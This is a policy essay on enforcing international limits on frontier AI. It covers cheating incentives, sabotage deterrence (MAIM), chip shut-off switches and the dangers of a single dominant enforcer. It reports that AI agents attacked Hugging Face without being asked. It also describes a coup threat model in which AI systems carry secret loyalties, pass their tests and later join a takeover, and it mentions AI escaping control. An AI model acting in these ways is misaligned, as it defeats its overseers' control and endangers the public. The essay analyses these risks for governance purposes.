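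### When the threat to resume is enough

Suppose two equally strong states have agreed to stop frontier development, and one of them is thinking of cheating in secret. Time runs in equal periods, which could be months or years. Whether cheating pays depends on five quantities:

- *v* is what each state gets per period while both hold back.
- *g* is what a violator gets per period while it cheats undetected.
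- *r* is what each gets per period once both are racing.
- *δ* is the weight a state puts on the next period compared with the present one, between 0 and 1.
- *T* is the number of periods before the other side detects the cheating and responds.

A state that keeps the agreement gets *v* in every period. A violator gets *g* for *T* periods and *r* in every period after that. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

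*v* ≥ (1 − *δ*^*T*)*g* + *δ*^*T* *r*

The right-hand side is a weighted average of *g* and *r*. The longer the violator escapes a response, the closer the average is to *g*. The table uses the invented values *v* = 10, *g* = 14, *r* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9.

| Periods before a response (*T*) | Average value of cheating | Does restraint (10) hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 4 | 7.4 | Yes |
| 8 | 9.7 | Yes |
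| 9 | 10.1 | No |
| 12 | 11.2 | No |

The political scientist James Fearon derived a continuous-time version of this condition in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He also found that unequal agreements are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. In the example, if mutual restraint gave one state 8 per period and the other 12, the state getting 8 would cheat unless the other could respond within four periods instead of eight.

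*T* includes the time a government takes to act on what it knows. The United States took five years to withdraw from the missile treaty after publicly accusing Russia of violating it.

For AI, this condition is too easy to meet. If a period is a month and each government values next month at 99% of this one, the same payoffs can sustain restraint even when cheating goes undetected for 91 months, more than seven years. That result depends on the assumption that the injured state can restart the race on equal terms however late it discovers the cheating, but a violator with a seven-year head start in AI might already have won.

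### Breakout time and a decisive lead

Suppose instead that a violator needs four periods to secure a lasting lead, worth 50 per period once secured. If nobody responds during those four periods, cheating is worth about 38 per period on average (with *δ* at 0.9 again), compared with 10 for restraint. A harsher threat would not help, because the punishment would come after the violator had secured its lead.

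Enforcement between equals therefore depends mainly on whether one side can respond to the other's violation well within the breakout time. A rival that takes three months to notice a violation has 21 months left to act if the forbidden system takes two years to build, but only one month if it takes four months.

Governments can lengthen the breakout time by limiting the data centres each side may keep. If both sides keep large data centres for permitted AI, a violator can switch its own to forbidden work almost immediately. If they have dismantled most of their data centres, a violator must first obtain chips and build somewhere to run them, which takes longer and is easier to see. But both sides would then have less computing power for permitted uses, and the honest side would need longer to restart its own programme.

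Onni Aarne and James Petrie treat cheating as a gamble on winning the race in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). They set the value of mutual restraint at 1 and the value of losing the race at 0, the same as a catastrophe. Cheating then pays when

*W* × (1 − *D*) × *P* > 1

*W* is the value of winning compared with mutual restraint, *D* is the chance that an open race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *P* is the chance that the first to cheat wins. Quick detection keeps *P* close to 50%. The table shows the value of *P* above which cheating is better than restraint.

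| Value of winning (*W*) | No risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 74% | 95% | Never pays |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 71% | Never pays |
| 3 | 33% | 37% | 48% | 67% |

Aarne and Petrie consider a *W* of up to 1.5 and a risk of at least 10% reasonable. With a *W* of 1.5 and a 10% risk, a violator would need about a 74% chance of winning, and they think it would be very unlikely to have that chance if it were detected quickly. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to *W*. A government that valued winning three times as much as restraint and saw a 10% risk would cheat even if its rival noticed immediately, because a 50% chance of winning would be enough.

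The formula also makes agreements look somewhat too stable, since most governments would rather lose a race to a human rival than die in a catastrophe. And it suggests that a state well ahead of its rival may not want to sign. With an 80% chance of winning and a *W* of 1.5, a government would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. The trailing state could offer concessions to make signing worthwhile.

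### Whether fear of extinction removes the motive to cheat

A threat to resume the race may be hard to believe if the race might kill everyone. In the first example, making the race much worse for both sides (*r* = −50) would let restraint survive a delay of 26 periods instead of 8. But a government that carried out this threat would put its own people in greater danger, so a violator might reasonably expect it to back down. Barrett's treaties have a similar weakness, because members would often do better to forgive a cheat than to punish it.

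Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments that feared ASI would hardly need the threat. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they write that leaders who understood the danger would have no incentive to build ASI, because it would kill them too. Such leaders would keep to a treaty and help enforce it for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them.

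Aarne and Petrie's formula gives the same result for leaders who are frightened enough of catastrophe. If they put the risk above 1 − 1/*W*, cheating is never worthwhile, however good the odds of winning. With a *W* of 1.5, the threshold is one-third.

But each government also has to know that the other is frightened. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum score the possible outcomes to illustrate how supporters of an AI race see the choice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. If neither state races, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. With these scores, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

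Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because they think racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit and winning may be worth less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing alone is worth only 2 and racing together only 1. A state then prefers to hold back if its rival does (3 rather than 2), but it still prefers to race if its rival races (1 rather than 0). Neither government would want to exploit the other, but mistrust could still lead both to race, so they would need inspections for reassurance.

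Reciprocity is weakest when the two governments disagree about the danger. A government that thinks the risk is small and wants to win has a motive to cheat. If its rival expects superintelligence to kill everyone, the rival has little reason to carry out a threat to build it, so the first government has good reason to doubt that the rival would respond by racing.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some leaders may not be convinced. They concede that a state might be reckless enough to go ahead if its leader saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone dies. They answer that a coalition of frightened powers could deter such a state by making clear that its members would defend themselves, and they name the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. This might well deter a small state. But if the sceptic were the United States or China,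 it would be missing from the coalition, and the others would have to threaten a nuclear power.

Beliefs can also change after a treaty takes effect. A president who signed out of fear might have a successor who thinks the danger was exaggerated. Fear of extinction could make an agreement much easier to enforce while both governments felt it, but neither could count on the other to stay afraid for decades.

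### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A government that is afraid to resume the race could try to sabotage its rival's project instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to do this. They doubt that fear of the technology will be enough to restrain governments, because officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI rather than fall behind a rival.

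Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a play on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each great power holds back from a bid for superintelligence because it expects the others to disable the project before it succeeds. A state would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI, giving the target chances to back down along the way. These attacks would not need a treaty to authorise them, unlike the Protective Actions in the MIRI draft.

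Hendrycks's clearest example of what should trigger an attack is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that a foreign government could recognize one in time. He points out that companies hand their research over to AI gradually, so there may be no clear moment when the recursion starts. Developers often cannot predict what their own next model will be able to do, and a rival would have to judge from what its spies could find out. By the time the recursion was obvious, very little breakout time might be left.

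The proposal would use the threat of attack to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it needs inspections to detect. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This would lengthen the breakout time, but states would have to give up or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI.

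Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precisely defined red line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. If talks fail to make the line clear, a small act of sabotage can show the target that it has crossed one.

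The power grid is a favourable example, however, because everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, whereas a company could automate AI research internally in small steps. Abecassis's earlier line would be easier for foreign governments to monitor, since chip factories and large data centres are hard to hide.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. Abecassis notes that the Stuxnet worm probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run is corrupted can restart from an earlier saved copy. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued, but more slowly. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, add that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked.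 It might therefore continue and risk an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if the project survives. A state that expects attacks has to spend money on protection instead of research, and hardening its data centres gives others evidence of its intentions. Delay also has some value because it adds to the breakout time. Six extra months could give other governments enough time to organise sanctions or negotiate, but only if they used it.

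The most serious danger is escalation. Rehman and colleagues fear that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, and the critic Jason Ross Arnold thinks a sudden advance in AI could catch governments off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers and that agreed steps and better communication would reduce them. This is a fair point about the race, but it doesn't show that nuclear powers would stop at the lower steps once they had begun attacking each other. Hendrycks and colleagues mention American plans against China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, but the United States never carried them out.

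MAIM also requires each side to leave its projects open to attack. Oscar Delaney writes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that this could mean building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity. But a rival that can sabotage a laboratory may also be able to steal its models. If governments protected their projects thoroughly instead, cyberattacks would achieve less, and the threat would then depend on missiles, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue.

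Delaney had earlier criticised MAIM together with Peter Wildeford, whose blog published *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. In his later review he divides the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70% likely).
- Given that, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
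- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, and the steps are not really independent. Delaney notes, for example, that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the Americans to fight back. Even if all three steps happened, one side might later try again in secret unless the two had a reliable way to check on each other.

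### Switching off each other's chips

Aarne and Petrie describe a less violent way for each side to stop the other. Every advanced AI chip would contain a second, tamper-resistant processor that controls what the chip can do. In one version, the chip's operating rules expire after a fixed time, such as three months, and the chip locks unless the approving states sign new ones. If both the United States and China had to sign, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. Scher and colleagues suggest mutual shut-off switches for a similar reason.

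A switch of this kind would remove the main weakness of reciprocity. The honest side could stop the forbidden work without bombing anything, and it would not have to restart a race it feared or catch up with a violator already ahead. However, if the chips' current rules had three months left, the eight-week training run in the earlier Chinese example could still finish after the other side refused to renew them. Weekly renewal would be fast enough to interrupt the run, but it would give each government 52 chances a year to threaten the other.

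The switch also lets each government threaten the other's economy. The more an economy depends on AI, the more damage a refusal to sign would do, and a government might refuse in order to win a dispute about trade or Taiwan. To limit this, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number of the approving states extend the existing rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. This could work with several approvers but not with only two. If one signature were enough, each government could keep its own chips running forever and the switch would be useless. If both were necessary, either government could still refuse to sign until the other made concessions.

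A third approver that both sides trusted could settle such disputes, though the two governments would have to give it real power over their chips. The switch could also apply only to chips for AI research, while those that run existing systems continue under fixed rules. Banks and hospitals would then keep working during a dispute. Aarne and Petrie warn that such rules would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

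If one state secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, it could refuse to renew everyone else's and be the only one still able to develop AI. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that relies on verification alone may be more stable. Each side would keep chips that it could start using again as soon as it caught the other cheating.

The two governments would also need to trust the hardware. Each could supply one of two control processors whose outputs had to match, and both could help make the protective casings around them. Inspectors could test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one altered chip when there were 1,000, and would be almost certain to pick one when there were 20,000, though they would still have to recognise what was wrong with it.

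None of this would control the chips that states already have. Governments would have to register, adapt or destroy those, and a state could hide some and report them lost. Until someone builds a switch that both governments trust, it seems sensible to plan for an agreement that works without one.

### Why two powers may wait too long

Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce. In the first example, raising *δ* from 0.9 to 0.95 lets restraint survive a delay of 17 periods instead of 8. But Fearon argues that patience also makes an agreement harder to reach. Usually, many agreements would be better for both sides than none, but the sides prefer different ones. The longer they expect the terms to last, the more each can gain by holding out for better terms.

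In one version of his model, two states each wait for the other to give in. Each knows what it loses per period without an agreement, somewhere between 1 and 2, but not what the other loses. If both discount the future by 10% per period, a state that loses 1.2 is prepared to hold out for about 11 periods, while a state that loses 1.8 is prepared to hold out for about one period. If they discount the future by 5%, both are prepared to hold out twice as long.

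In AI negotiations, then, the government less afraid of a race could wait longer and would tend to get better terms. A frightened government would therefore have reason to hide its fear. Washington and Beijing might both play down the danger while negotiating, and so fail to learn that the other was also afraid, which would help them trust each other.

Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time. A temporary pause might therefore be easier to agree on than a permanent ban. A fixed end date would tempt each state to cheat in the last months, when it would have little cooperation left to lose. Fearon considers this problem minor if the two sides do not know exactly when cooperation will end. A pause that lasted until researchers passed an agreed safety test would have no known end date, though the two governments could argue about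 whether the researchers had passed.

States that expect any agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously. Doubts about enforcement may therefore explain the absence of American–Chinese negotiations on limits as much as disagreement over terms does. If so, better inspections could help start negotiations as well as enforce any resulting agreement.

In Fearon's model, the same agreements remain available for as long as the talks continue. But AI developers keep finding ways to get more capable systems from the same chips, so a violator will need less time and less hardware to build a forbidden system. If the two governments spend years holding out for better terms, they may reach an agreement that leaves too little time to catch a violator.

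## Enforcement by one dominant power: who could do it and what the dangers are

Two equal powers can bargain for years over an AI agreement and still find it hard to punish each other for breaking it. A state strong enough to enforce the rules alone would not need anyone's consent or depend on partners whom a violator could turn against it. But no state today can impose rules on the United States or China. Anyone who proposes a single enforcer has to explain how it would come to exist and what would restrain it afterwards.

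### What a single enforcer would do better

Suppose a chip embargo works only if four supplying states all join it, and each has a 90% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all four join is about 66% (0.9^4). A single state that controlled the whole supply, and was just as willing, would impose the embargo 90% of the time. It could also act at once, while a few weeks of consultation between four governments would use up much of the eight-week training run in the earlier example.

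Free riding would matter less too, because a dominant state knows that nobody else will enforce the monopoly. Its threats are also easier to believe, because the target can do little to retaliate. Britain gave way over Suez in 1956 partly because the United States could damage the pound and Britain could do far less damage in return.

All this assumes that the dominant state wants the rule. A group can sometimes replace a member that loses interest, but if the only enforcer loses interest, enforcement ends. The obvious candidate today is the United States, and its president does not want to slow AI down. In September 2026 Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*) and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). This case fits well with Kindleberger's account of the 1930s, in which the United States was strong enough to lead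 but refused.

### Proposals for American leadership

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest argument for an American enforcer in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that a lead of a few months might decide who dominates whom, so each would be tempted to break out of it. He argues that a secret AI project might overturn the balance of power, which a secret crash programme could not have done under the arms control of the 1980s because both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons.

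Aschenbrenner therefore wants the democracies to build a lead of perhaps two years. They could use part of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. Those countries would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs.

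His precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which he says rested ultimately on American military power. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty together and each restrained its own allies.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would secure its chip supply, delay its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its rivals were better off accepting the same bargain than competing. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* suggested that the AI Amodei envisioned might even secure "the long-term hegemony of Western democracies".

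The physicist Max Tegmark reported that some people in Washington and the AI industry privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that the strategy would harm American security, chiefly because he expects the AI systems to escape control before anyone can win with them. A critic in *Current Affairs* objected that Amodei divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies.

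Anthropic still argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules. By September Amodei was more worried about speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
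2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The New Indian Express describes four levels within the third step, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the American–Soviet talks that limited strategic missiles. The newspaper's commentator doubts that the model fits, because satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

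Amodei would keep the American lead in the meantime. He wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), the reasoning is that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. In November, Amodei again combined talks with China and export controls, and added that he considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

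In 2024 Amodei hoped that a decisive advantage would leave rivals with little choice, but in 2026 he wants to negotiate while the advantage is still modest. Other recent proposals also treat the lead as leverage. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends extending the lead to buy time and strengthen the American position in negotiations. It also recommends speeding up work on verification so that governments that distrust each other can make agreements.

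Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI expect a deal to come suddenly. They told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the Senate would not ratify a treaty, but that an AI disaster with a large death toll would lead Trump to negotiate directly with Xi. They want the United States to have its enforcement tools ready before then, and say it could not currently verify with confidence that China had stopped.

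A lead may be less useful for getting an agreement than these proposals assume. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leading state pauses while the state behind it sprints to catch up. The trailing state stops sprinting if its fear of a catastrophe grows, but not if its chip supply is cut. Agreement also becomes harder as the value of winning rises, so a leader who says the winner of the AI race will win everything makes a deal less likely.

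### Whether any state is dominant now

The United States leads in AI by only months. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, contains the most detailed recent estimates.

| Measure of the American lead | Months |
|---|---|
| Average gap between publicly released models, as Epoch AI measures it | 7 |
| Same gap, allowing for models that American companies hold back before release | about 9 |
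| Gap if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones | 13–14 |
| Lead that Aschenbrenner considers healthy | 24 |

The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The Institute for Progress calculates that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about half of it. Chinese developers also buy training data cheaply a few months after American laboratories have paid full price for it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences against distillation have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them.

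Even if every such defence worked, the lead would still be well short of two years. Better models would not bring military dominance by themselves. Bauschard points out that somebody has to mine the minerals, build the factories and manufacture the drones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates that America has about ten times China's computing power, but considers China ahead in most advanced manufacturing.

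Sebastian Mallaby notes in *The AI Trilemma* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the United States does not control its own chip supply. An American embargo therefore needs at least the consent of a few allies.

China's nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle. The US Defense Department estimated in December 2025 that China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. It also thought China had probably loaded more than 100 long-range missiles into new silos. If an American surprise attack had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 missiles, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 37% (0.99^100). To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attackers would need about a 99.9% chance against each missile, and they would still have to find China's submarines and mobile launchers.

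Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. It might locate the quietest submarines, sabotage launchers with swarms of tiny drones and produce enough interceptors to stop any remaining missiles. He compares a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's 20-to-30-year technological lead over Iraq in 1991. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so that war does not show that a technological lead can overcome them.

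Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers, though they allow that AI less general than AGI might be enough to do so. Nobody has evidence that would settle this. If AI starts improving itself quickly, a lead of months could become much more valuable than it is now, so a small lead in 2026 may not be a good guide to how much a lead will matter later.

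The United States can currently coerce most countries but not China, and China cannot compel the United States. Either would have to become dominant before it could enforce the rule alone, and the most likely way to do that is to build the AI that the rule is supposed to forbid. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so for them this defeats the purpose. Aschenbrenner thinks a developer with enough time could make one safe, so he considers the risk worth taking. They disagree about having a single enforcer largely because they disagree about whether anyone could control the AI it would have to build.

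### The enforcer exempts itself

A state that nobody can punish has little reason to obey its own rule. It might say that it needs stronger AI to catch violators, and it might well mean it, since it would lose its position if another state overtook it. The nuclear powers kept their arsenals under the NPT, and the permanent members of the Security Council gave themselves a veto. Aschenbrenner's plan similarly exempts the United States, which would develop superintelligence while other countries accept limits.

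The rest of the world could still gain something. Suppose three rival projects each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they create a risk of about 27% (1 − 0.9^3). An enforcer that ran one project and stopped the other two would reduce this to 10%, and it could also work more slowly without competitors. But someone who puts the risk of each project at 90% would see little benefit, because the total would fall only from 99.9% to 90%.

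The remaining danger would come from the enforcer's own laboratories, which outsiders would be least able to check. American companies have not shown that being ahead makes them safer. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

An enforcer could avoid this danger by applying the limit to itself, and the loss of lead might be tolerable. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead and each doubling contributes equally, one doubling gives a little over three months (13/4). American companies that gave up half the computing power they use for frontier development would therefore lose about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk's analysis also concludes that slowing down would shrink the American lead less than many people think, partly because Chinese developers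 would have fewer American advances to copy. Under a complete halt, however, China could keep going until it caught up.

### The rule becomes a pretext

Inspectors looking for forbidden AI would learn much about a rival's industry and armed forces, and a government that decides who may buy chips can also decide which foreign companies succeed. Iraq shows the dangers of both inspection and punishment. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that American investigators later failed to find. Many officials had believed the weapons existed. The Security Council had not authorised the invasion, but no other state could stop it.

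China already suspects the motives behind American proposals on AI. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the newspaper accusing Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and to shut China out of global AI governance. The accusation serves China's interests, but the suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants the United States to slow down while protecting its lead over China.

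A rule can work even when its enforcer has mixed motives. A chip embargo that enriches American companies can still keep chips out of a forbidden project, and private gain is one of the reasons states punish violators at all. But mixed motives do lasting damage to the enforcer's credibility. If it accused one innocent rival for every real violator, an accusation alone would have only an even chance of being true, and the allies whose factories it needed might stop believing it. An independent body could check the evidence if the enforcer were willing to share it.

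### A rival strikes before it is too late

If China believed the United States was about to become permanently dominant, it might act while it still could. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. Bostrom warned more generally in 2005 that creating a singleton by force could be very costly in a world with other strong powers.

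Suppose, using invented numbers, that domination by the leader would do a rival 100 units of harm, a war would do it 40, and an attack would have a 50% chance of preventing the domination. The rival would gain by attacking if it thought the leader had more than an 80% chance of becoming dominant (40/50). If it trusted the leader to treat it well, so that domination would do only 60 units of harm, an attack would never be worthwhile. Even if domination were otherwise certain, attacking would prevent an average of 30 units of harm, less than the 40 caused by the war.

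This is why the promise of non-interference is so important to Aschenbrenner's plan. But he would make the offer only once it was clear that the United States would win, which is when rivals would be most tempted to attack. The promise would also be hard to believe, since a dominant United States could break it without being punished. China could trust an earlier offer more, while it could still retaliate, but it would also have less need to accept. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think preventive war is most plausible when the leading state cannot credibly commit to not dominating the others.

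Some things limit this danger. An attack on the United States could lead to China's destruction, and in the 1960s both superpowers considered attacking China's nuclear programme but did not. Astral Codex Ten also argued in 2025 that Chinese leaders did not really believe in superintelligence. If so, they would be unlikely to go to war to prevent it, although an American project that came close to success might change their minds.

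### A few people take over the enforcing state

Until now, seizing a state has required many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow and failed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection even in an established democracy.

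They describe three ways a person or small group might use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could make its systems secretly loyal to them, so that military robots would pass their tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion and hacking until the group was strong enough to take over.

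Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on what future systems may be able to do. But people who disagree about much else share the concern. Kumari reports that Altman has named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two main dangers of AI. Aschenbrenner, thinking of China, fears a dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army. The mechanism he describes is not specific to China, however, and he admits that anyone who held this power would find it hard to resist using it.

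A single enforcer would make the danger worse, because whoever took it over would control enforcement of the rule worldwide, and no foreign state would have AI strong enough to help anyone who resisted. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and design them to refuse to help with a coup. They also want several institutions to have access to the strongest systems, and governments to buy the AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. These measures would be more useful than most because they rely on people inside the state, whom a hegemon still has to deal with. The danger would also be much smaller if the enforcer obeyed its own limit and never built such powerful systems.

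### Mistakes that nobody outside can correct

Bostrom lists several ways other states limit the damage when one state makes a disastrous choice. Competitors may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and ideas from more successful societies may reach it or inspire reform. For example, Stalin's government suppressed genetics in 1948, and the field recovered in the Soviet Union in the 1960s partly because scientists abroad had kept working on it. Bostrom writes that none of these protections would operate under a bad singleton, and that improved surveillance might make such a singleton permanent.

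A dominant power enforcing a limit on AI might set the limit too low and deprive the world of medical advances for decades, or set it too high and allow a dangerous system. It might also decide wrongly that someone had solved the problem of controlling superintelligence. Only the people it governed or employed could then object, because there would be no other independent government to test the claim or refuse to go along.

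Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. Another remedy is to limit the enforcer's authority to frontier AI, so that countries still compete in everything else and can learn better ways of living from each other. A narrow mandate would probably restrain an ordinary hegemon, which is constrained by costs and allies and can decline as earlier hegemons did. It would be much less reliable against a state with superintelligence. Aschenbrenner notes that no past dictatorship was permanent, but thinks superintelligence could remove nearly every historical threat to a dictator's rule.

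### Who would enforce the safeguards

People who worry about these dangers propose joint control, limits on what the enforcer may build, outside inspection and expiry dates. Each is easy to write into a treaty, but somebody has to make the enforcer comply, and a true hegemon is by definition too strong for the others to compel.

Joint control works only if the partners hold something that the enforcer needs. Giving the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan a vote would restrain the United States if American chip production depended on them, because they could cut off supplies. The vote would mean little once the United States had built its own factories. Their reliance on American protection would also make them reluctant to use that vote. China would be a stronger check, but an arrangement that China could block would no longer have a single enforcer.

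A government can bind its own companies more easily than itself. In November Amodei proposed American legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provisions to slow frontier AI development as a whole. Courts and regulators could enforce such a law against a laboratory, but would find it harder to enforce against a president who ordered a secret military project. Congress could also repeal the law if it came to believe that China was catching up.

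Outside inspectors could at least raise the alarm. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that the White House accord of September recommended similar steps across the industry. But evaluators see only what a company and its government allow, and the government could send them away. Their warning would be useful only if somebody could act on it, such as voters, legislators, company staff or a foreign power with some leverage left.

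An expiry date would end the enforcer's legal authority unless the other states renewed it, a default similar to the Iran snapback's. Expiry would hurt an enforcer that depended on foreign inspectors, bases or chip suppliers, because the other states could withdraw that help on the agreed day. It would not take away superintelligence or a military advantage the enforcer had gained by then. The date should therefore fall before the enforcer can do without the others, but nobody can predict when that will be. An early date also shortens the time violators must wait for the enforcer's authority to end.

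The safeguards therefore become less effective as the enforcer grows stronger. They could restrain a leading state that still needed its allies. Such a state could enforce a rule against most countries, but probably not against China. If a state became strong enough to compel China, the only dependable restraints on it would be domestic.

### Whether an unrestrained race would be worse

Continuing without a treaty may concentrate power even more than a treaty would. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, including the centralised data centres, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. But they think the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a private company, perhaps together with parts of a government, will probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If it works as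 intended, they write, control might rest with 1 to 10 people. Their agreement would prevent anyone from building superintelligence and leave time to set up institutions that could govern it.

The figure of 1 to 10 is a guess, and a government might step in before a company got that far. The comparison is still strong, because the powers to track chips and inspect data centres can support a police state but do not create an army that needs no soldiers. Scher and colleagues also propose limiting those powers through multilateral control, a narrow mandate and transparency, and they name conditions for ending the halt, such as a multi-year record of solving AI control problems. A government that liked its new powers could keep saying that researchers had not met them.

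They favour a treaty over a race, but that doesn't mean they favour a hegemon, and their council of two would not contain one. An American enforcer of the kind Aschenbrenner describes would first have to win the race, so it would concentrate power in the way they want to avoid.

Bostrom adds a reason to settle the matter early. A state or small group that gained a decisive technological advantage could form a singleton on its own terms and take most of the benefits. If governments set up a common authority before anyone had that advantage, they might share the benefits more fairly, because each would still have something to bargain with.
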